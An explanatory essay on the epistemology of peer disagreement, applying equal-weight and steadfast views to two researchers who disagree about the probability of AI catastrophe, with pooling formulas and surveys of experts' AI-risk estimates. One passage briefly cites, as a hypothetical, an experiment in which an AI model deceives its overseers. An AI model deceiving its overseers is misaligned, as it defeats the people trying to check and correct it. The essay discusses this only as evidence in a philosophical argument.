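# The steadfast view of peer disagreement applied to AI-risk credences

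## What peer disagreement is, and the case for giving equal weight

Peer disagreement occurs when two people who are equally well informed about a question, and equally good at judging such questions, learn that they have reached different answers. Philosophers ask what each of them should then believe. Some say that a person who has weighed the evidence well may keep their own view, or most of it. Others say that both people must move toward each other's view, and many of these philosophers think each person should give the other's judgement exactly as much weight as their own.

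Suppose two researchers, Ada and Ben, have read the same arguments about AI catastrophe and discussed them for years. Ada thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe before 2100, while Ben thinks the chance is 2%. Neither is hiding anything from the other, and each thinks the other is capable and honest.

Their two numbers are credences, or degrees of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A credence in AI catastrophe is often called p(doom), but "AI-risk credence" is a plainer term. Ada's 50% is her own-lights credence, the one supported by her own assessment of the arguments before she considers what anyone else thinks. Her all-things-considered credence is the one she holds after taking into account the views of Ben and everyone like him. The dispute over peer disagreement is about how far her all-things-considered credence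 may or must differ from her own-lights credence.

### Peers, and two kinds of evidence

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, calls two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general intellectual virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, point out that exact equality hardly ever occurs, so the philosophical notion of a peer is an idealization. Kelly compares being peers to being the same height, which is true or false depending on how finely one measures.

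Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses "peer" differently: you count someone as a peer about a claim if you think that, supposing you disagree about it, the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken. Ada may grant that Ben has read everything she has read and is just as clever and careful, and still expect him to be the one in error if they disagree about AI, perhaps because she thinks he is wrong on several related questions. Ben is then her peer by the first definition but not by Elga's. Elga defends his usage by arguing that it would be odd to call someone your equal on a claim while expecting them to be wrong whenever you disagree. The definition matters because his view requires Ada to give equal weight only to people she counts as peers, and he relies on this class being narrow when he discusses political disputes in which every issue is entangled with others.

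Ben's opinion is also an unusual sort of evidence. First-order evidence bears directly on the disputed question, while higher-order evidence bears on how well someone has judged the first-order evidence. Chen and Worsnip, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, illustrate the difference with an election. A poll showing a large Democratic lead is first-order evidence that a Democrat will win. A record showing that you habitually overrate the evidence for outcomes you hope for is higher-order evidence that your confidence is irrational, though it has no bearing on how people will vote. For Ada, an experiment in which an AI model deceived its overseers would be first-order evidence, and a discovery that her past forecasts about technology were too pessimistic would be higher-order evidence.

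Most writers on both sides treat a peer's disagreement as higher-order evidence. On this view, Ben's 2% is evidence that Ada has misread the arguments. Chen and Worsnip argue that disagreement can also be ordinary first-order evidence, and that neglect of this role has made resisting a move toward a peer's view look easier than it is.

The positions form a spectrum. At the steadfast end, Kelly argues that once someone has scrutinised the evidence thoroughly, a peer's strong disagreement does not by itself make it irrational to keep the same belief. Elga describes two views that lead to this kind of result. On the extra weight view, you may favour your own assessment because it is yours. On the right-reasons view, the peer who weighed the shared evidence correctly may keep their belief, and the other must revise theirs. Conciliationism is the family of views on which both peers must revise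 their beliefs, and the equal weight view is the strongest commonly held version. As Feldman and Warfield observe, nobody defends the view that a peer's disagreement never matters, so the debate is about how much it matters and to whom.

### What "splitting the difference" could mean

On a common reading, equal weight means that peers should split the difference. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* says that if one peer is at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, both should adopt the simple average, 0.5. Many of the best-known examples are also symmetrical around one half, so some other ways of averaging would give the same answer. For Ada and Ben, the choice of method makes a large difference.

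The plain average of Ada's 50% and Ben's 2% is 26%. The main alternative is to average the logarithms of their odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so Ada's odds are 1 and Ben's are 2/98, or 1/49. Averaging the logarithms gives the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of 1 × 1/49, or 1/7. Odds of 1/7 correspond to a probability of 1/8, or 12.5%.

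A third method multiplies the odds. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues propose it in *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016) and call it Upco. Ada's odds are 1 and Ben's are 1/49, so the product is 1/49 and both end at 2%. The table shows the results of all three methods for this case and for one where Ben's credence is 0.1% and Ada's is still 50%.

| Method | Ben at 2% | Ben at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
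| Plain average | 26% | about 25% |
| Average of log-odds | 12.5% | about 3% |
| Product of odds (Upco) | 2% | 0.1% |

A plain average of probabilities barely changes when one expert's estimate drops from one in fifty to one in a thousand. An average of log-odds changes much more, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives this sensitivity to experts' low probabilities as a reason to prefer averaging log-odds. It also reports that the method typically does better than plain averaging on real forecasting data.

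All three methods can claim to give equal weight. Easwaran and colleagues hold that the essence of the view is anonymity, meaning that the result depends on which credences the peers report and never on who reports them. If Ada had come out at 2% and Ben at 50%, none of the answers in the table's first column would change. They also argue that a good rule must sometimes give a result outside the range of the two opinions. In their example, from a 2009 paper by David Christensen, a doctor who is 97% confident of a drug dosage learns that an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96% confident of the same dosage. The first doctor should surely become more confident, but any average would make her less confident.

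Upco still suits Ada and Ben badly. In its basic form, it is meant for people whose evidence is completely independent, but Ada and Ben have read the same papers, so multiplying would count the same evidence twice. Log-odds averaging seems closer to their situation because it avoids this double counting. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), it is exact when two reports repeat the same evidence. However, two flawless readers of the same evidence would presumably report the same number, and Ada and Ben do not. At least one of them may have misread the evidence, and the result does not settle what to do about that.

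Another defect of plain averaging is that the result depends on whether peers average before or after seeing new evidence. Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, gives the example of two peers who know that a coin is either fair or certain to land heads. One has credence 0.8 that it is biased, the other 0.2. If they average first, both move to 0.5, and seeing one toss land heads then raises both to about 0.67. If they see the toss first, they move to about 0.89 and 0.33, which average to about 0.61. Averaging log-odds instead gives 0.67 in either order. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, also argue that averaging conflicts with the standard Bayesian rule for learning from evidence, and complain that the view's defenders had never stated a precise rule for changing one's credence.

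Elga does not state any of these formulas. He says that his view "does not in general call for simply averaging" two people's probabilities, because you may count an adviser as a peer on arithmetic but as less than a peer on euthanasia. Wilson replies that this only limits where averaging applies. He thinks Elga is still committed to meeting halfway when two people are peers on the issue at hand, because Elga offers no other method. The instruction to give equal weight therefore leaves open, by itself, any answer from 2% to 26% for Ada and Ben.

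### The horse races

The main argument for equal weight does not depend on any of these formulas. Elga starts with an example in which you and a friend judge a race between Horse A and Horse B. Before the race, you think that your friend is as good a judge as you are, and that if you disagree, each of you is equally likely to be wrong. After the race, you are confident that A won, and she is equally confident that B did. Nobody tells you the official result.

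Suppose you could now reasonably be 70% confident that you are the one who got it right. You would then have evidence that you judged this race correctly and she misjudged it, and so some evidence that you are the better judge, even though all that has happened is that the two of you disagreed.

One race gives only slight evidence, so Elga extends the case to a long series. You compare your verdicts with hers, still with no outside information about who won, and each time you disagree you are 70% confident that you are right. If the errors in different races are independent, then after ten disagreements you should be about 85% confident that you were right more often than she was, and after a hundred, more than 99.9% confident. You would have concluded that you are the better judge just by checking her answers against your own. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping, and Elga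 compares it to testing your colour vision by looking at a series of walls and noting each time that the wall is the colour it appears to be.

Since the conclusion is absurd, you should not be 70% confident that you are right, or have any other confidence above one half. A parallel argument rules out confidence below one half, so when you learn of the disagreement, you should think it 50% likely that you are right. Elga then replaces the race with a factual claim that two people assess from the same evidence, and says that the same reasoning applies.

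The bootstrapping argument is very strong against the extra weight view, because the fact that a judgement is your own is no reason to expect it to be accurate. The right-reasons view is harder to refute. It permits confidence only to the person who read the evidence better, and its defender can say that this person has the evidence itself to go on, as well as a list of verdicts. Elga replies that the bootstrapping is absurd even then, because a judge who had done better would still learn nothing about who did better by comparing answers. Kelly and other defenders of steadfastness dispute, among other things, whether that reply begs the question.

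### The refined rule

A flat 50% cannot be right in every case, because you sometimes know something about the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose the day is very hot, and you know that your friend cannot think straight in the heat. If you believed beforehand that she would be the mistaken one in 80% of hot-weather disagreements, you should now be 80% confident that she is mistaken. Elga accounts for this in the general statement of his view, which holds that when you find that an adviser disagrees with you, your probability of being right should equal your prior probability of being right, conditional on what you have learned about the circumstances.

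"Prior" here means prior to thinking the disputed issue through and learning what the adviser concluded, though not necessarily earlier in time. Ada formed her view of AI risk long before she met Ben, so she had no earlier opinion of him. She must instead set aside her detailed reasoning about AI catastrophe, and what she knows of his, and ask who would then seem more likely to be right. Elga compares this to asking what you think of Jennifer Lopez from having met her, leaving aside what you have read in the tabloids.

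"Conditional" means taking account of the circumstances of the disagreement: who had more coffee or scratch paper, how confident each person felt, whether the sum involved a step that one of them often gets wrong. The circumstances may not include the reasoning that led you to your answer. If they did, working out the conditional probability would mean thinking the issue through again, and your own conclusion would influence the result. Without this restriction, Elga concedes, the rule would reduce to the ordinary advice to update on all your evidence. Wilson thinks the rule as stated still amounts to little more than that, and that the equal weighting comes entirely from the definition of a peer. He notes that someone whose prior opinion was "whenever we disagree, I am right" could follow the rule and never change their mind.

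The refined rule also covers advisers whom you rate above or below yourself, and a footnote extends it from yes-or-no verdicts to credences. Ada needs this extension because a credence of 50% is not simply right or wrong. She should set her own reasoning aside and ask what probability she would give to catastrophe on learning that she would end up at 50% and Ben at 2%. The rule doesn't specify the answer, which might be 26%, 12.5% or something else, depending on how she expects each of them to err. If she thought that people who immerse themselves in arguments about disaster tend to overrate them, she might go below both averages.

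### The restaurant bill and the demand for independence

Christensen (2007) reaches a similar position in *Epistemology of Disagreement* from an everyday case. You and four friends share a restaurant bill, add a 20% tip and agree to split the total evenly. You do the sum in your head and become highly confident that each share is $43. One friend does the same and gets $45. Over many dinners the two of you have been equally reliable, and when you have disagreed she has been right as often as you. Neither of you is tired tonight, has drunk more wine or feels less sure than usual. Christensen thinks it clear that you should lower your confidence in $43 and raise it in $45, and he would give the two answers roughly equal credence.

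He then asks why you may not simply say, "It's $43, so she has slipped." Her answer is some evidence that she has made a mistake, but it is just as much evidence that you have. He compares the situation to two watches of the same make with equally good records, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20. You have no reason to trust the first more just because it is on your wrist. The point also applies outside arithmetic. Suppose two meteorologists with equal track records study the same data, and one estimates a 55% chance of rain and the other 45%. If someone had asked them that morning who would more likely be wrong if they reached those figures, each would have said the chances were even. Each already knew that, in such a case, they would have convincing reasoning for their own figure, so having it now gives them no new information.

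Christensen draws two principles from cases like these. The first is that you should assess the possible explanations of a disagreement independently of your own reasoning on the disputed matter. The second is that you should move toward your friend's view to the extent that your own error then explains the disagreement as well as your friend's error does. When the two explanations are equally good, you should come close to splitting the difference. He supports this last claim with an example of two doctors, one 65% confident in diagnosis A and the other 65% confident in the rival diagnosis B. If the second doctor is known to be slightly more reliable, the first should end up leaning toward B, which means moving more than halfway. It would then be strange if the first doctor should move much less than halfway when the two are equally reliable.

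In an interview with 3:16 AM, he describes this demand for independence as the main difference between the two camps. Conciliationists say you may not dismiss a disagreement by relying on the reasoning behind your original opinion, while steadfast philosophers tend to say you may, at least when that reasoning was good.

Giving equal weight means that someone who got the answer right must sometimes give it up. Christensen accepts this and defends it with a case that involves no disagreement. A doctor has just worked out a patient's dosage when she learns that someone earlier gave her a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes at such tasks. She ought to have the figure checked even if she is among the other 1%, because she cannot rationally be confident that she is. Disagreement with a peer is a milder warning of the same kind, and though it can be misleading, so can any other evidence.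 Christensen applies the point to philosophy, including his own paper. If half of his peers read it and remained unpersuaded, he might have to hold its conclusions with less confidence.

Christensen argues against avoiding this conclusion by supposing that the evidence permits more than one reasonable credence, so that Ada and Ben are both rational as they stand. He imagines the same two doctors considering an excruciating treatment that makes sense only if A is true. The first doctor could hardly prescribe it while granting that his colleague's 35% credence in A is as well supported as his own 65%. Unless he thinks she has weighed the evidence less well, he should move toward her. Even if the evidence permits a range of reasonable credences, a gap as wide as the one between 2% and 50% would be some sign that at least one of the two people is outside that range.

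The diners and the meteorologists both have long records of checked answers. The diners can check their sums with a calculator, and the meteorologists can check their forecasts the next day. Ada and Ben have no past AI catastrophes to test their judgement against, so any claim that they are equally reliable about this question has to rest on weaker grounds, such as their records on other questions. Neither philosopher's argument provides stronger grounds, because both assume that you already rate the other person as an equal.

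### When the other answer is absurd

An obvious objection is that some answers deserve no weight, whoever gives them. Elga discusses a variant of the restaurant case in which you calculate your share of a modest dinner as $28 and your friend calculates it as $280. He agrees that you need not treat the two answers as equally likely to be right, and thinks that the refined rule explains why. The circumstances of the disagreement include the fact that her answer strikes you as insane. The rule therefore uses the probability you would have given, before doing the sum, to being right if you disagreed and found her answer insane, and you would have said that you would very probably be right.

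The explanation depends on your knowing how her answer strikes you but not how yours strikes her. Elga says that if she finds your answer of $28 just as crazy, and each of you has had to back down about half the time in many past disputes of this kind, you should go back to thinking the two answers equally likely.

In Christensen's own version, the friend arrives at a share of $450, which is more than the whole bill. He handles it by comparing the kinds of reasoning behind the two opinions. Your confidence that the share is not $450 rests on a common-sense check, which is much less prone to error than mental arithmetic, and your friend has probably not made that check. Strong conviction alone would not justify dismissing the friend's answer. Christensen imagines a lottery with a million tickets, each printed with three numbers whose sum is the number entered in the draw. You add the numbers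 on a friend's ticket and find that it lost, as you were nearly certain it would. She adds them and finds that it won. Your confidence should drop sharply, because you both relied on the same kind of addition.

Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, accepts equal weight but finds both explanations inadequate. He doubts that your evidence of having made the common-sense check is independent of your reasoning, since you know about the check only by remembering or introspecting on that reasoning. He also thinks it is clearly wrong to take $450 seriously just because your friend finds your answer as absurd as you find hers. He holds that you can simply see that $450 is false, just as you can see that 2 + 2 = 4, and that this gives you evidence that she either lacks or fails to respond to.

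None of the three will help Ada much. She may find Ben's 2% absurd, but he may find her 50% absurd, and neither has a record of being right in such disputes. A diner can reject a share of the bill that exceeds the total, but there is no similar quick check on the probability of AI catastrophe, and nobody can simply see what that probability is. To keep her 50%, Ada needs either a reason, independent of her arguments about AI, to think Ben is the worse judge, or a case for letting those arguments themselves count against him.

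## Kelly's and van Inwagen's cases for keeping one's own credence

Thomas Kelly and Peter van Inwagen think people can rationally keep beliefs that their equals reject, though neither was writing about AI. Kelly argues that the reasoning behind a belief may itself be a reason to give less weight to the opinion of someone who disputes it. Van Inwagen mostly reports that he has such beliefs and cannot explain what entitles him to them.

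Kelly limits his thesis to someone who has "thoroughly scrutinized the available evidence and arguments" on a question. He thinks that holding firm against a peer may even be the only reasonable response for that person. The thesis does not apply to a reader who has skimmed two essays on AI risk. Kelly says that if you have carefully studied what I have only glanced at, I should defer to you to some extent, even though we have both seen the same material.

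### Why Aumann's theorem does not settle the matter

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved a result that seems to rule out Kelly's thesis. Suppose two people start from the same prior probabilities and revise their beliefs by the standard Bayesian rule. Suppose also that their current credences are common knowledge, so that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Aumann showed that their credences must then be the same.

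Kelly replies that the assumption of common priors excludes the cases at issue. A person's priors determine how they would respond to any evidence, so two people with the same priors and the same evidence already agree. The people Aumann describes differ only because each has seen things the other has not, and each treats the other's opinion as a stand-in for the missing evidence. Kelly thinks this is good reasoning, and it would apply to Ada if Ben worked at an AI company and knew of unpublished experiments. But Ada and Ben have read the same arguments and weigh them differently. By the time Kelly wrote, economists had relaxed several of Aumann's other assumptions but still needed common priors.

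If rational people ought to have the same priors, then at least one of Ada and Ben is irrational, but it does not follow that both should change their credences.

### The appeal to symmetry

The case for moving one's credence has to rest on symmetry instead. Kelly quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that if he has no more reason to suspect error in another mind than in his own, comparing the two judgements reduces him to "a state of neutrality". An outsider who knew only that two equally able judges disagreed would treat them alike. It also seems inconsistent to stop trusting a peer's reading of the evidence once you have seen the evidence yourself, if you would have trusted it before.

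Kelly answers that the symmetry holds only until the two people assess the evidence. After that, one may have assessed it well and the other badly, and that difference bears on whose judgement to trust. Assuming that the two are still on a par begs the question. The outsider has to ignore the difference because he cannot see it, but Ada can examine the arguments herself.

Ada can also continue to regard Ben as her peer. Two equally skilled chess players do not always draw, and sometimes one wins decisively. Similarly, Ada can think she has done better this time without thinking that she is the better judge in general, or that Ben is more likely than she is to make a mistake next time.

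Ben can say the same about her. Kelly accepts this and holds that who is reasonable usually depends on whose conclusion the evidence actually supports. This is the right-reasons view, and it conflicts with Christensen's demand for independence. Kelly has shown that this demand is a substantial assumption that the facts of the case do not force anyone to accept, but he has not shown that it is false.

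### Dissenters who might have existed

Kelly also argues that the actual existence of dissenters matters less than it seems. His example is Newcomb's Problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. One-Boxers take only the closed box, and Two-Boxers take both. Kelly supposes that the philosophers who know the arguments are about evenly divided.

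Kelly argues that if a tyrant killed all the One-Boxers, the resulting consensus would be no reason to take both boxes. He then imagines a world with no tyrant and no new argument, in which everyone who has studied Newcomb's problem happens to find the case for one box more convincing. A student who masters the arguments there meets only One-Boxers, while in our world she meets equal numbers of both. Kelly very much doubts that she should reach different conclusions in the two worlds. In the unanimous world, she can still see that people as able as her teachers might have become Two-Boxers. Whether that should trouble her depends on how good the argument for two boxes is, so the number of people on each side adds nothing. Similarly, hardly any philosophers believe that we cannot know whether other people have minds, but philosophers do not treat this as an objection to the sceptical arguments.

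The tyrant example is convincing because murder has no bearing on the quality of arguments. The unanimous world is less convincing because when many capable people work through the same arguments separately and reach the same conclusion, the most likely explanation is usually that the arguments favour it. Kelly excludes this explanation by stipulating that the agreement just happened, but people rarely know that about a real consensus.

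### Van Inwagen and David Lewis

In *Quam dilecta* (1994), van Inwagen asks how he can go on believing three things that David Lewis rejected: that free will is incompatible with determinism, that unrealised possibilities are not physical objects, and that human beings are not extended in time as they are in space. Lewis was among the most admired philosophers of his generation and, according to van Inwagen, perfectly understood every argument van Inwagen could offer.

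In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything* (1996), van Inwagen's "best guess" at an answer is that he has some philosophical insight into these three questions that Lewis lacks. It must be one he cannot communicate, since he has tried his best to do so and failed. He adds that this guess may be wrong. He is confident only that the question has some good answer, partly because his beliefs seem to him undeniably true and partly because he wants to be able to accept some important philosophical theses. The second reason explains why he hopes for an answer, but it is not evidence that there is one.

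He finds the same pattern outside philosophy. Learned and honest people disagree about whether capital punishment deters crime, and few of them give up their political beliefs as a result. Stringer and Wolpoff, two leading experts on the Neanderthals, used the same fossil record to support incompatible histories of human evolution.

Van Inwagen uses these examples to challenge critics of religion. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Van Inwagen observes that writers use this principle against religious belief but almost never against Marxism, Freudianism or their own philosophical opinions. He argues that if only public evidence counts, such as documents, measurements and stated arguments, then most philosophical and political beliefs also fail Clifford's test, because public evidence good enough to justify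 them would have produced much more agreement. If private insight also counts, the critics cannot know that religious believers lack it.

Van Inwagen argues only that the double standard exists. He says he has not shown any religious, philosophical or political belief to be justified, and is only recording his conviction that some are. His 2010 paper, *We're Right. They're Wrong*, goes no further. As Feldman and Warfield summarise it, he cannot give up his disputed beliefs or accept that they are irrational, but he also cannot answer the arguments for suspending judgement. Whitaker (2020), in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, points out that van Inwagen also denies that one body of evidence can support two opposed conclusions. He therefore needs the private insight, because if he and Lewis had exactly the same evidence, at least one of them believed something that it did not support.

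### Can the other side claim an insight too?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks van Inwagen's position is plainly biased. In *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he complains that van Inwagen is surest of all that he must somehow be justified in disagreeing with a much smarter man who has understood all the same arguments. Hanson thinks such a person should admit his case is weak and become much less certain.

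A commenter replied that van Inwagen never says Lewis is the better philosopher, and that the two men's positions are symmetrical by any outward test. This counters Hanson's suggestion that van Inwagen was disagreeing with a superior, but the symmetry makes the appeal to insight harder to defend. Lewis could have claimed an incommunicable insight that van Inwagen lacked, and neither man could have pointed to anything that favoured his own claim over the other's.

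*Reasonable Disagreement*, a reply on Overcoming Bias, tries to use this symmetry as a defence. It argues that what philosophers can communicate does not fully explain why they disagree, so each one's evidence must include private states. Some of these states are insights, and others are errors that their owners cannot tell from insights. It concludes that both philosophers are reasonable because each one's belief fits his own evidence. But if nobody can tell an insight from an error that feels like one, van Inwagen needs some reason to think that his own apparent insight is real once he learns that Lewis has one too. Whitaker calls this the problem of parity, in which each person may realise that things would seem the same to them if the other were right.

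Ada may have an intuition about how complex systems go wrong, and Ben about how predictions of disaster go wrong, that neither can fully put into words. Such intuition can be knowledge, as an experienced doctor's is, but we credit the doctor with knowledge because her diagnoses turn out to be right. Without a similar check, the claim to insight supports Ben's 2% as much as Ada's 50%.

### Being right without being able to tell

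Kelly faces a version of the same difficulty. Suppose Ada has read the evidence correctly and Ben has not, but each reading seems equally correct to the person who holds it. If both try to follow the rule "stand firm if you judged the evidence correctly", both will stand firm, and the rule will not correct Ben's mistake.

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly replies that two people can feel equally certain without being equally justified. Good and bad reasoning may feel the same from the inside, but nobody concludes that their results deserve equal trust. On his view, recognising that the evidence supports a conclusion justifies you in thinking that it does, and someone who wrongly takes it to support the opposite lacks that justification. Kelly's opponents must therefore hold that a person who sees correctly what the evidence supports is no better justified in thinking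 so than a person who gets it wrong, and he says that they have given no argument for this. He also denies that recognition always needs an independent check. For example, you can recognise that your total evidence supports the belief that the sun is larger than the moon, even though there is no evidence outside that total to confirm your judgement.

This is a good answer to the claim that Ada and Ben must be equally justified, but it doesn't help Ben discover his mistake. Kelly never claimed it would, and in his earlier paper he grants that it is often hard to work out what the evidence supports. The equal weight view is easier to follow, although it too relies on fallible judgements about who is a peer.

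The strength of Kelly's reply also depends on the subject. A mathematician who understands a valid proof has clearly recognised that the conclusion follows. But the evidence about AI catastrophe consists of analogies, experiments on present systems and conjectures about future ones. Someone who arrives at the best-supported probability from this evidence may have recognised that the evidence supports it, or may have made a lucky guess.

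### The total evidence view

In the 2010 paper, Kelly gives up part of his earlier position. He now holds that the rational credence depends on both the original evidence and what peers have concluded from it, a position he calls the total evidence view. He argues for it with two numerical cases.

In one of Kelly's cases, you have credence 0.2 in a hypothesis, your peer has 0.8, and the evidence supports 0.2. On the equal weight view, you should both move to 0.5. Kelly agrees that your peer should come down, and even that you should go up a little, but he finds it implausible that you should both move equally far when only one of you made a mistake. You now have the original evidence and the facts about how each of you responded to it. If you should both move to 0.5 whatever the original evidence was, then that evidence no longer matters, even though it determined the right credence before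 you learned of the disagreement.

In the other case, the peers have credences of 0.7 and 0.9, but the evidence supports only 0.3. Both accept the equal weight view, so they settle on 0.8. On that view, 0.8 is reasonable and a lower credence would be unreasonable. Yet each began with an unjustified opinion and has since only met someone who made a similar mistake. When they ask each other for their reasons, they give the same weak evidence.

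| Peers' credences | Original evidence supports | Equal weight view | Right-reasons view | Total evidence view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | between 0.2 and 0.5 |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | between 0.3 and 0.8 |

Kelly gives no formula for the last column, which shows only the ranges that his reasoning suggests.

A defender of equal weight could say that splitting the difference is necessary but not sufficient for a reasonable credence, because the peers must also have judged the original evidence well. That answers the objection about the pair who settle on 0.8, but it creates a problem in the case of the pair who began at 0.2 and 0.8. After splitting the difference, one would be reasonable and the other not, even though they would have the same evidence and the same credence of 0.5.

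Kelly also makes large concessions to conciliationism. He imagines a mathematician who has proved a famous conjecture and shows the proof to one colleague after another, each of whom independently declares it unsound. Kelly argues that she should become less confident, even though her proof is correct. If the whole profession's verdict should lower her confidence, then the first colleague's verdict should already have lowered it somewhat. Giving that verdict no weight would mean treating it as certain that the colleague was the one who erred. Kelly also largely abandons his earlier worry that counting a peer's opinion alongside the shared evidence counts the same evidence twice.

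On Kelly's view, the opinions of two opposed peers still count as part of the total evidence. Since together they favour neither side, they pull the rational credence toward the middle. With enough independent peers, the original evidence hardly matters, and Kelly's view gives practically the same results as equal weight. Kelly stresses that the peers must be independent. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. If a hundred students have adopted their teacher's opinion, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion.

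The evidence can also outweigh a peer's opinion. In the case of the $450 restaurant share, Kelly thinks you may dismiss your friend's answer just because you know what the bill was. He is not troubled by Elga's series of horse races either, because his own view does not permit you to favour yourself in every disagreement.

### Whether evidence supports only one credence

Kelly links the equal weight view to the uniqueness thesis, the claim that for any body of evidence and any proposition, exactly one credence is rational. Suppose your credence is 0.7, your peer's is slightly lower, and both are reasonable given the evidence. Each of you knew all along that the other's credence would be reasonable too. The equal weight view still requires you both to move, and it is hard to see why you should. Kelly concludes that defenders of the view should deny that such cases are possible, which means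 accepting uniqueness.

In Bayesian terms, uniqueness means that there is a single rational set of prior probabilities and that even the slightest departure from it is a fault. Even most Bayesians who want strict limits on rational priors do not go that far. Kelly thinks that uniqueness is false, but his main objections to equal weight do not depend on rejecting it, since he grants it there for the sake of argument.

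Christensen used his case of the two doctors to argue that peers should revise their credences even if uniqueness is false. Kelly's example also involves only a narrow range of credences, so it doesn't support the idea that Ada's 50% and Ben's 2% could both be reasonable.

### Does conciliationism undermine itself?

Able philosophers who know all the arguments reject conciliationism. Suppose that a defender has credence 0.9 in the equal weight view and meets a steadfast peer who has credence 0.1. By her own rule, she should drop to 0.5, and she can then no longer confidently recommend the rule. Brian Weatherson makes this objection in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (2013). Elga came to accept a form of it. According to Feldman and Warfield, he argues that a view which requires moving toward peers on every subject is incoherent when applied to itself, so he recommends doing so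 on every subject except disagreement. Critics can object that he makes this exception only to save the view.

Christensen makes no such exception, and had already applied his view to his own paper. In *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (2013), he denies that losing confidence in conciliationism in this way would show it to be false. Much weaker rules can also require people to lose confidence in them. It seems obvious that someone who has thought about a question for ten minutes should not trust their own answer over the unanimous verdict of better-informed people who have studied it for years. If all the experts rejected that rule, someone who had thought about it for ten minutes would have to give it up, even though it could still be correct.

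Jonathan Dixon answers in *No Hope for Conciliationism* (2024) that replies of this sort do not rescue conciliationism, because by its own standards its defenders cannot be confident of the replies either. If he is right, that is awkward for conciliationists but helps Ada little, because someone who is only half convinced that she must give weight to Ben's 2% is still not entitled to ignore it.

Kelly avoids the problem because he does not treat his peers' rejection of his thesis as a good reason to doubt it. In his first paper, he admits that their disagreement unsettles him, but thinks it would not if he were more rational. He does not think this consistency counts for much, though. He imagines being worn down into giving up his thesis after a talk at which every questioner thinks him wrong but none offers a compelling argument. This would be a craven surrender by his present standards,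 but a rational response to evidence by the standards he would then have adopted, so he could approve of his own reasoning either way.

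## What surveys and forecasting studies show about disagreement over AI catastrophe

Real disagreements about AI catastrophe can be even wider than the one between Ada and Ben. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1%. Surveys of other informed people give very different results, partly because the researchers chose different groups and asked about different outcomes.

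### People who work on the risk

In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

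Some of this spread may reflect different readings of the question rather than different beliefs about the risk. The question did not mention AI, so an answer could include other causes, and respondents understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another counted only futures in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive.

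Critics complained that the organisers had invited people with a shared outlook and given them memos by prominent members of the same circle. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Even so, people who think the danger is negligible have little reason to attend such a summit, so the median is a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe. The spread is more informative, because these people take the danger seriously and probably know much of the same literature, yet a quarter of them gave estimates of 14% or below and a quarter gave 50% or above.

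### AI researchers in general

AI researchers as a whole seem much less preoccupied with catastrophe. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers who had written AI papers, in June and July 2024. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 replies into about fifty categories. Only 3.4% of the replies mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. Another 4% were about alignment and control. On a separate question, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

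The 3% measures people's greatest worry, which can differ from their credence in extinction, though O'Donovan and colleagues present it as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation, because it is already doing harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, has the same problem. Each expert chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030, so someone who expects a catastrophe in 2060 had no reason to choose the risk that would cause it. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities.

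Two other surveys from 2026 also do not show respondents' credences. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. They could favour this whether their credence in catastrophe was 5% or 50%. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 national-security practitioners and policymakers. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Each person chose their own threshold, so the result does not show how probable they thought a catastrophe was.

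### How well researchers know the arguments

Field surveyed 111 graduate students and published researchers about their knowledge and beliefs. About a tenth of those invited took part. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about 9% worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

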